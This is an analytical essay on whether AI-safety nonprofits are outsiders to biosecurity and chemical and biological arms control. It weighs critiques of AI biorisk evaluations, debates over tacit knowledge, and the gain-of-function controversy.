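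AiXist was one of eleven NGOs that addressed the plenary, along with the Johns Hopkins centre and VERTIC. NGOs had no such chance in Geneva three weeks later. AiXist also reports that its side event on AI and chemical weapons at the 2024 conference was oversubscribed. It told the OPCW that it had no funding and relied entirely on part-time volunteers.

Kiyaei and Roul wrote a statement for the 2025 conference on behalf of AiXist, an Indian research group and a wider coalition of NGOs. They asked the OPCW to use AI for verification and asked governments to develop norms for AI in the chemical industry. They also asked for NGOs to have a place in the working group's deliberations and in future rounds of the research challenge. The working group had about a month left by then, so the request was more useful as a bid for a place in whatever follows it.

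Most of the other NGOs on the list have quite different concerns. Many represent survivors of chemical attacks, especially in Iraqi Kurdistan and Iran, and others are African environmental and youth groups. But an AI-safety group looking for working chemists could have found them there, since the list also includes American University's chemistry department and a German chemical industry association.

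### Why the ties are thinner

One explanation is that the OPCW has its own staff and advisers, so it has little need for a nonprofit to explain chemistry, whereas outside groups have more opportunities to help at the BWC. Chemical-weapons specialists also have their own long-standing meetings. For example, the Ministry of Defence's *International experts convene in London to tackle evolving chemical weapons threats* describes a conference of officials and scientists that has run since 1998.

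This only partly explains the thin attendance in The Hague. The working group recommended that the OPCW hire data scientists and software engineers, so the OPCW is evidently short of AI expertise, even if it mainly wants people who can build tools. The OPCW's self-sufficiency also does not explain the lack of chemistry benchmarks, because an AI-safety group needs chemists to judge whether a chatbot gives good chemical advice, however many the OPCW employs.

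A better explanation for the missing tests and staff is that chemical weapons rank low among catastrophic risks. A contagious pathogen can spread far beyond its release site, while a chemical weapon harms only the people its contents reach, so a group that ranks dangers by the worst possible death toll will put biology first. The forecasting surveys described earlier reflect this priority, since their questions were about epidemics. AI-safety groups' public statements are less selective. For instance, the red line from the Beijing dialogue refers to both the biological and chemical weapons conventions.

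In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain says that AI could change the threat from chemical weapons, but that Russia is the gravest danger to the convention. Britain accuses Russia of using toxic chemicals in Ukraine and is also worried about reports from Sudan. An AI-safety group that came to The Hague to discuss future models would be competing for attention with allegations of ongoing chemical attacks.

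Donors could also be responsible, since the large grants described earlier went to biosecurity groups, and there seems to be no chemical counterpart to SecureBio. Donors who worry most about extreme risks would choose biology for the same reason that AI-safety groups do, so this explanation is not entirely separate. But money also matters in its own right, because writing a good test or running a laboratory trial is expensive, and a volunteer group such as AiXist could hardly pay dozens of chemists to write questions.

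Lack of money is a less convincing reason for staying away from The Hague. Travel costs keep some NGOs away, and the Society for the Study of Peace and Conflict suggests using a trust fund to help them. But AiXist attended with no funding, and the Center for AI Safety, which has received large grants, could presumably have paid for travel and a hotel. Unless governments turned down its application, it more likely had other priorities.

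## The argument that AI-safety groups remain outsiders

A group can attend a field's meetings for years and still have no say in what the field does. An insider is someone whose opinion counts while a decision is still open. Public records can reveal four marks of this:

1. Officials or practitioners consult the group before they decide.
2. The group publishes where practitioners publish, such as in virology journals.
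3. Its staff hold posts in the field's institutions.
4. Government delegations cite its work.

Consultation matters most but is the hardest to observe because much of it is private. Insider status also depends on the field. A virologist with hundreds of papers may be unknown to the diplomats in Geneva, and few of those diplomats could judge the papers.

The argument that AI-safety groups are outsiders has four premises. The first is that these groups worry about novices and pandemics, while arms-control specialists worry about governments and compliance with treaties. The second is that the groups trust test results that scholars of past weapons programmes consider weak evidence. The third is that their contacts with practitioners go through a few intermediary organisations. The fourth is that many virologists distrust people who campaign about biological risk. These criticisms come from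 different critics, most of whom were not writing specifically about AI-safety nonprofits.

Disagreements about threats and evidence support this argument only if they separate AI-safety groups from the established field, because insiders often disagree with each other about threats and evidence too.

### Novices or governments

In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott warn that AI could turn "amateurs into capable threat actors". They want access limits to tighten as models improve, because a model that surpasses experts might help design deadlier viruses. They treat governments as defenders who need time to prepare, not as possible attackers.

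Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, noted that biological weapons had been used extremely rarely and that attacks by violent groups had been basic, such as a cult's contamination of salad bars with salmonella. They thought AI as it stood in 2024 was unlikely to change this within a few years. They welcomed the money and attention that AI had brought to the subject, but feared an "overly narrow threat focus". They wanted analysts to ask why governments and violent groups choose or avoid a weapon, as well as what technology allows. The US State Department's arms-control bureau sponsored the article, which is at least one sign that these specialists were insiders.

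Treaty diplomats have yet another set of concerns. According to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), the five small groups that handled the BWC working group's hardest problems that August covered trade restrictions, laboratory declarations, compliance and verification, an assistance fund, and science and technology. None of the groups was specifically about AI, though the science and technology group could cover it.

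The disagreement is easier to follow if the risk from biological weapons is treated as the product of four quantities: the number of people or governments that could try to use one, the share that would try, their chance of success, and the harm a successful attack would do. Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI greatly increases the number of people with a real chance of success. Lentzos and colleagues put more weight on the decision to try, and doubt that information alone raises the chance of success much.

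Suppose, for illustration, that 100 million people use a capable model, one in ten million of them would try to start an epidemic, and AI raises each attacker's chance of success from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. The expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.001 to 0.01, which is still less than the 0.02 from a single government with a 2% chance of using a working weapon. Slightly different numbers would reverse the order, so people can agree on the evidence and still rank the threats differently.

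Specialists in government programmes also disagree about how much technology matters. Cross and Carus (2025) weigh it against military usefulness and bureaucratic politics as factors that might lead states to adopt biological weapons and start an arms race. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence website, argues that pandemics and biological weapons require fundamentally different responses, and criticises the lack of an American department that brings the two together. The analyst Al Mauroni is unimpressed by much of this debate. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, he quotes a warning about a safety system that "fixates on guarding against the next pandemic", then doubts that the partnerships it proposes between AI companies and government agencies will ever happen.

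That warning applies to established biosecurity bodies as much as to AI-safety groups. The Johns Hopkins centre and NTI both plan for severe epidemics, and Lentzos and colleagues trace worst-case exercises back to at least 2001, when Dark Winter simulated a smallpox attack. An AI-safety group that puts pandemics first may have different priorities from treaty diplomats, but many others in biosecurity share its focus.

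Some people who work on AI and biology are also moving towards the arms-control view. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience discusses how AI could help states such as Russia. He thinks the field is too fixated on novices and should pay more attention to attackers with moderate skill and resources. Donors who worry about extreme risks have also funded work on governments. One of them, Longview Philanthropy, supported a collection of essays on how to dissuade states from developing biological weapons (NTI, 2024).

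In that collection, NTI says it hopes to help create an "epistemic community", a network of recognised experts that policymakers can draw on. This suggests that in 2024 the established field still lacked such a network for its own central problem, so AI-safety groups were not the only ones without a place in one.

### Tacit knowledge and what tests measure

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, deputy director of the biodefence programme at George Mason University, makes the most detailed case against relying on test results. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she argues that analysts confuse access to instructions with the ability to carry them out. Her main example is the Soviet anthrax weapon. A Russian institute designed it and sent samples and extensive instructions to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, but the factory still needed five years to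 produce it. Its staff made progress only after the designers came to work beside them, and then spent three more years adapting the process to local conditions.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also thinks most analysts define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as tips that someone could write down. Some of it belongs to individuals, who may not know they have it. Some belongs to a team and largely disappears when the team breaks up. Some is part of how an organisation works. An AI model might supply the tips, but a user without the right background could not tell good advice from bad. She adds that a pathogen is not yet a weapon, and that most assessments cover only the early stages of making one.

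Her evidence comes partly from interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists, which she describes in Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. The Americans told her they had needed about two decades to understand their agents well enough. A new Soviet centre needed about five years, although it employed leading virologists and had experienced weapons scientists to train them. Several former weapons scientists first told her a terrorist group could do the work easily, then changed their minds when she asked them to go through it stage by stage.

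These cases are strong evidence that expertise used to be slow to acquire, but weaker evidence about how far a good AI adviser could shorten the process, since nobody in them had one. Luca Righetti, the podcast's interviewer, similarly suggested that new tools might take time to have an effect. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would not rule out the use of AI for a biological weapon, and she wanted analysts to study particular users in particular settings. Righetti later helped design the laboratory trial with 153 novices, which was partly a study of that kind.

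In *AI and bio threat assessments*, Kathleen Vogel of Arizona State University accepts that AI could become a concern for weapons development, but writes that "that possibility remains distant". She expects AI to help governments search publications and purchasing records for signs of a banned programme, but argues that it cannot assess tacit skills and is poor at judging intentions, because it works with information that people can put into data. An AI-safety group that accepted her argument would have to be more cautious about both alarming AI test scores and relying on AI for weapons inspections.

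80,000 Hours takes nearly the opposite view. In its introduction to the Moulange interview, *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work*, it acknowledges that experts who relied on tacit knowledge as a barrier have been right so far, but claims that "as of 2025 that reassurance is crumbling". One of its examples is a project in which scientists used AI to design new viruses that infect bacteria, then built them in a laboratory and found that many worked. The project is impressive evidence of what experts can do with AI, but much weaker evidence of what novices can do, because trained scientists did the laboratory work.

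The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* offers a reasonable position between these two. It suggests that AI "could erode traditional barriers of tacit knowledge", especially as laboratories become more automated and standardised, though it may not transform the danger.

AI researchers have also criticised the tests. Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the published safety tests of eight AI developers in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg argue that benchmarks are informative mainly when a model does badly. A low score suggests the model adds little danger, but a high score could mean either real danger or skill at answering questions.

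Other kinds of test were too poorly described for outsiders to interpret. For example, Anthropic reported a test in which people using only the internet scored 25%, and set a threshold for serious concern at five times that level. Ho and Berg pointed out that this threshold would be 125%, which makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%. As of June 2025, they had found no published biological test results from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

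They concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that chatbots could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but they thought the danger plausible enough that Anthropic was "largely justified" in adding safeguards. Someone who doubts the evidence can therefore support the same precautions as someone who finds it convincing. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley still differs from them because she does not want regulation to be the first response to a new technology. She prefers export controls and on-site inspections under the BWC, which would make it harder for a secret programme to bring its people and materials together.

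The people who make the tests accept much of this criticism. SecureBio has said that its virology test does not measure how hazardous a model is, and four of the test's authors, including Seth Donoughe and Jasper Götting, gave Ho and Berg comments on their analysis. The two sides disagree mainly about degree. Ho and Berg consider the virology test much more informative than WMDP because it asks about practical problems, and they note that its format is harder than ordinary multiple choice. They also think sceptics may exaggerate the importance of physical skill, since some tacit knowledge is a matter of judgement.

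In the podcast, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubted that a machine could learn to judge whether cells look healthy. The virology test partly addresses this doubt. Many of its questions included an image, and some models still outscored the virologists, so AI can evidently interpret at least some of what a scientist sees. Whether the person receiving the advice can act on it is a separate question.

The laboratory trial tested that directly and found no clear benefit, though it could easily have missed a moderate one. It also left much of the tacit-knowledge argument untested. Participants had a stocked laboratory, so they did not have to obtain one, and eight weeks is too short for a team to develop much shared knowledge. Ho and Berg had warned that such a trial could overestimate the danger by supplying equipment, or underestimate it by giving people less time and motivation than a real attacker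 would have.

Some writers on AI now share the sceptics' concern. In *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, Olvera explains how biologists learn from mentors and repeated failure. Her editor grants in the introduction that some people in AI safety may be exaggerating the danger of biological weapons, at least for the next several years. Olvera thanks Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins and David Manheim of ALTER for their comments. A reader who had worked with DNA called her account "a slight exaggeration", so people with laboratory experience do not all agree about how hard the work is. Even the most sceptical biosecurity experts Olvera interviewed expected laboratory robots to eventually make expertise easier to transfer.

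The evidence also goes out of date quickly. In December 2024, according to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, researchers from several universities and companies concluded that current models posed no immediate risk. By April 2025 OpenAI had decided that its own models were approaching its "high" risk level. OpenAI's change of mind is a reason to give less weight to judgements about 2024's models, including that of Lentzos and colleagues, though it does not prove the researchers wrong.

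Scholars of weapons programmes disagree with AI-safety groups about evidence, but people who work on AI also disagree about it among themselves. Epoch AI has made some of the same criticisms as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley without becoming an outsider to AI safety.

### Contacts through a few organisations

One way to test the claim that AI-safety groups have no contacts of their own is to consider which contacts they would keep without a bridging organisation. Without SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) would lose its best-documented route to working virologists. It would keep whatever contacts remain from the academic consortium that wrote questions for WMDP. Without NTI, Concordia AI would lose its place in the AIxBio Global Forum but could continue working with Tianjin University's biosafety centre.

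METR's tie to the laboratory trial depends more on one employee, Righetti, than on any bridging organisation, so it is direct but might end if he changed jobs. The Simon Institute and AI Safety Asia have organised their own events for diplomats. The premise is therefore too strong for the best-connected groups, though it may well be true of many smaller ones, whose contacts nobody has surveyed.

Relying on intermediaries does little to distinguish AI-safety groups from other specialists. A university virologist who wanted to influence the BWC would probably need an introduction from a body such as VERTIC or the Johns Hopkins centre. The groups' main weakness is that they depend on very few intermediaries. If SecureBio changed its priorities, the AI-safety groups that rely on it could not easily find another partner that knows both virology and AI testing as well.

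Informal contacts are harder to count. A US government employee who works on oversight of risky pathogen research wrote *Advice on communicating in and around the biosecurity policy* for the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and many of its members work on AI safety or biosecurity. The employee regularly advises the movement's newer members on entering biosecurity. These conversations do not appear in any list of participants or authors, so a survey based on public records will make the communities look further apart than they are.

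### The dispute over risky pathogen research

Virologists and their critics have argued for years about gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new ability. Much of this research is harmless, and the dispute is about a small number of experiments that might make a dangerous virus deadlier or more contagious. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) reports that scientists felt the controversy had affected virology as a whole. Changing rules had delayed or discouraged even lower-risk work on influenza and coronaviruses, and scientists whose work might fall under the rules faced a slow, opaque and restrictive review system.

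Covid-19 made the dispute much more bitter, because some people suspected that such research had caused the pandemic. In December 2022 four scientists published an editorial titled *Virology in Peril and the Greater Risk To Science* (Imperiale, Casadevall and colleagues, 2022). In a longer commentary in January 2023, *Virology under the Microscope*, Goodrum, Lowen and colleagues (2023) accused "a small but vocal group" of confusing legitimate questions about laboratory safety with uncertainty about the origin of Covid-19. They wrote that this often led to "ill-informed condemnation of virology".

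Goodrum and colleagues accepted that some experiments carry more risk than benefit and that regulators should prevent them. But they argued that the vast majority of virology experiments could not make a virus more likely to cause a pandemic, and that existing rules already covered the rare exceptions. They listed useful products of gain-of-function methods, including vaccines and cancer treatments. They wanted scientists with relevant expertise to settle the details of oversight, and Congress to supervise rather than write the restrictions itself.

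*Rational Discourse on Virology and Pandemics* (Bahry, 2023) answered the commentary in one of the same journals. Bahry counted 156 authors on the commentary and called the safe uses of gain-of-function methods they defended a "red herring", because nobody had feared a pandemic from a Covid-19 vaccine. In his reading, none of the listed experiments that created or enhanced a potential pandemic virus had led to an approved medical product. He also thought scientists had dismissed a laboratory accident too quickly in 2020, and that they could not expect to regulate themselves while denying it. *Statement in Support of* (Speck, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2023) had dozens more scientists as authors, which showed that the commentary had wide backing.

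Undark's *Should We Make Viruses More Dangerous* (2025), which introduces a discussion with Arturo Casadevall, one of the commentary's authors, describes the debate as more heated since Covid-19. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a leading critic, told the magazine Persuasion that the results of such experiments may not apply even to another strain of the same virus. The campaign group Biosafety Now publishes weekly essays on the subject. One of them, Wain-Hobson's *Spineless. Again*, is about a 2025 meeting of scientists on the dangers of biotechnology, and its title was unlikely to persuade those who attended.

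The dispute is not simply between virologists and biosecurity specialists. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* counts microbiologists among the critics. On the other side, Gronvall, a biosecurity scholar, joined several virologists in opposing proposed American oversight rules. Rasmussen, Gronvall and colleagues (2024) argued in the Journal of Virology that the rules would be impractical, would not make research safer and would slow pandemic preparation.

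Goodrum and colleagues complain about critics of virology, not AI-safety groups. The best evidence that the distrust extends further is *Advice on communicating in and around the biosecurity policy*, in which the government employee reports often hearing effective altruists say that governments should simply ban all gain-of-function research. Many virologists felt that health security professionals wanted "to take away their jobs", and some feared harassment or investigation. The employee paraphrases a common opinion among them, that people who write opinion pieces and blog posts "don't know anything about how the science actually works".

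This shows distrust of a movement that overlaps with AI safety, but not of AI-safety nonprofits. Nobody appears to have asked virologists what they think of METR or CAIS. Dozens of virologists wrote questions for SecureBio, so suspicion evidently did not prevent cooperation. But those who distrusted the project presumably stayed away and would not appear in its results.

AI-safety groups have an advantage because they mostly ask AI companies, not virologists, to accept restrictions. They could lose that advantage if companies adopt their proposals. Under the user checks that Hendrycks and Hiscott favour, a virologist who already finds government review slow would also need a company's permission to ask an AI model, a common research tool, about certain pathogens. If that process worked badly, AI-safety groups could be drawn into a dispute they did not start.

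### Support from established figures

Tom Inglesby's support is strong evidence against the outsider argument. He directs the Johns Hopkins centre, has called for governments to require tests of new models, signed NTI's statement with Hendrycks and spoke at the Simon Institute's briefing for diplomats. An established specialist who thought the concern foolish would be very unlikely to do all this. Still, Inglesby is one person, and his support does not give any AI-safety group a regular say in biosecurity decisions.

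Governments and biosecurity bodies have also begun to address AI. The United States has proposed using AI to verify the BWC, NTI has its Forum, and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense has made AI one of its technology priorities. These developments show that AI is now a normal subject for the field, but they are much weaker evidence that AI-safety groups are insiders, because there is little sign that those groups caused them.

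Wider interest could make AI-safety groups less important, even if they helped persuade governments to take the danger seriously. An established body that hires its own AI specialists has less reason to consult a nonprofit. A 2026 commentary in Time proposes partnerships in which people with security clearances would combine secret intelligence with data from technology companies and third parties. A nonprofit could take part only if it had suitable data or staff with clearances, so AI-safety groups could be excluded from the most important discussions of the danger.

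### Whether the label fits SecureBio

The table applies the four marks to AI-safety nonprofits in the strict sense, to SecureBio and to a clear insider.

| Mark | AI-safety nonprofits | SecureBio | Johns Hopkins centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulted before decisions | No known case at either weapons treaty | AI developers have it test models before release | Panama and Peru worked with it on proposals for the BWC |
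| Publishes where practitioners do | Mostly preprints and reports | Mostly preprints and reports | Yes, including in the Journal of Virology |
| Posts in the field's institutions | One named member of NTI's Forum, and none in the OPCW's AI group | Technical adviser to one of the Forum's working groups | Former staff in the US government |
| Cited by delegations | No known case | No known case, though its test came up at a US House hearing | Governments have debated guidelines it helped to develop |

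Whether an AI-safety group is an outsider depends on the field. SecureBio is an insider among people who test what AI can do in biology. It would be odd to call it an outsider to biosecurity, its stated purpose, or to call Götting, who has a doctorate in virology, an outsider to laboratory science. But SecureBio has little visible standing in treaty diplomacy.

The label "outsider" fits AI-safety nonprofits in the strict sense well in arms control. It fits less well in biosecurity, where some of them work with established organizations and share their concern about pandemics. They are outsiders to virology by training and publication record, but so are most biosecurity policy specialists and nearly all diplomats.

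### What distance is good for

In Hear This Idea, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley traces the belief that biological weapons are easy to make to the 1980s, and says American officials, intelligence agencies and biosecurity experts have repeated it ever since. If she is right, AI-safety groups took their concern about amateurs from these insiders, and their mistake, if it is one, was to trust them too much.

She is an example of how being an outsider can help. Her doctorate is in economics, and she reached her conclusions by asking weapons scientists about their work in more detail than they were used to. Practitioners can also misjudge how hard their work is for others. Virologists greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed in the laboratory trial. An outsider may find it easier to ask whether something that feels simple to an expert is simple for anyone else.

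Outsiders also have less to lose. Virologists depend on continuing their research, and someone replying to the government employee's advice argued that virologists' dislike of a ban does not show it would be wrong. This is fair, but AI-safety groups have interests too. Most of their donors and staff joined because they thought AI was dangerous, so a finding that AI adds little to biological risk would be awkward for them.

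Distance from the field causes problems when people do not know what it has already tried. Another reply came from a researcher who had helped write a 2021 article on dual-use research. The researcher had thought the article's call for oversight at every stage, from first idea to publication, was fairly new, then discovered that a US advisory board had recommended the same thing by 2007. The employee describes a smaller embarrassment, when they criticised US "regulations" on such research in front of someone who had written them. That person pointed out that they were policies, not regulations. Neither mistake was serious, but an expert who hears several like them may stop listening before the newcomer asks a good question.

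In 2015, virology researchers who had carried out controversial gain-of-function experiments wrote an article with critics who wanted more scrutiny, setting out where they disagreed. Test makers and scholars of tacit knowledge could follow this example and go further by designing a study together. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants researchers to watch scientists use AI in their ordinary work, while Ho and Berg want more physical trials. The two methods are compatible, and if both sides agreed in advance which results would change their minds, neither could easily dismiss the findings as outsiders' work.
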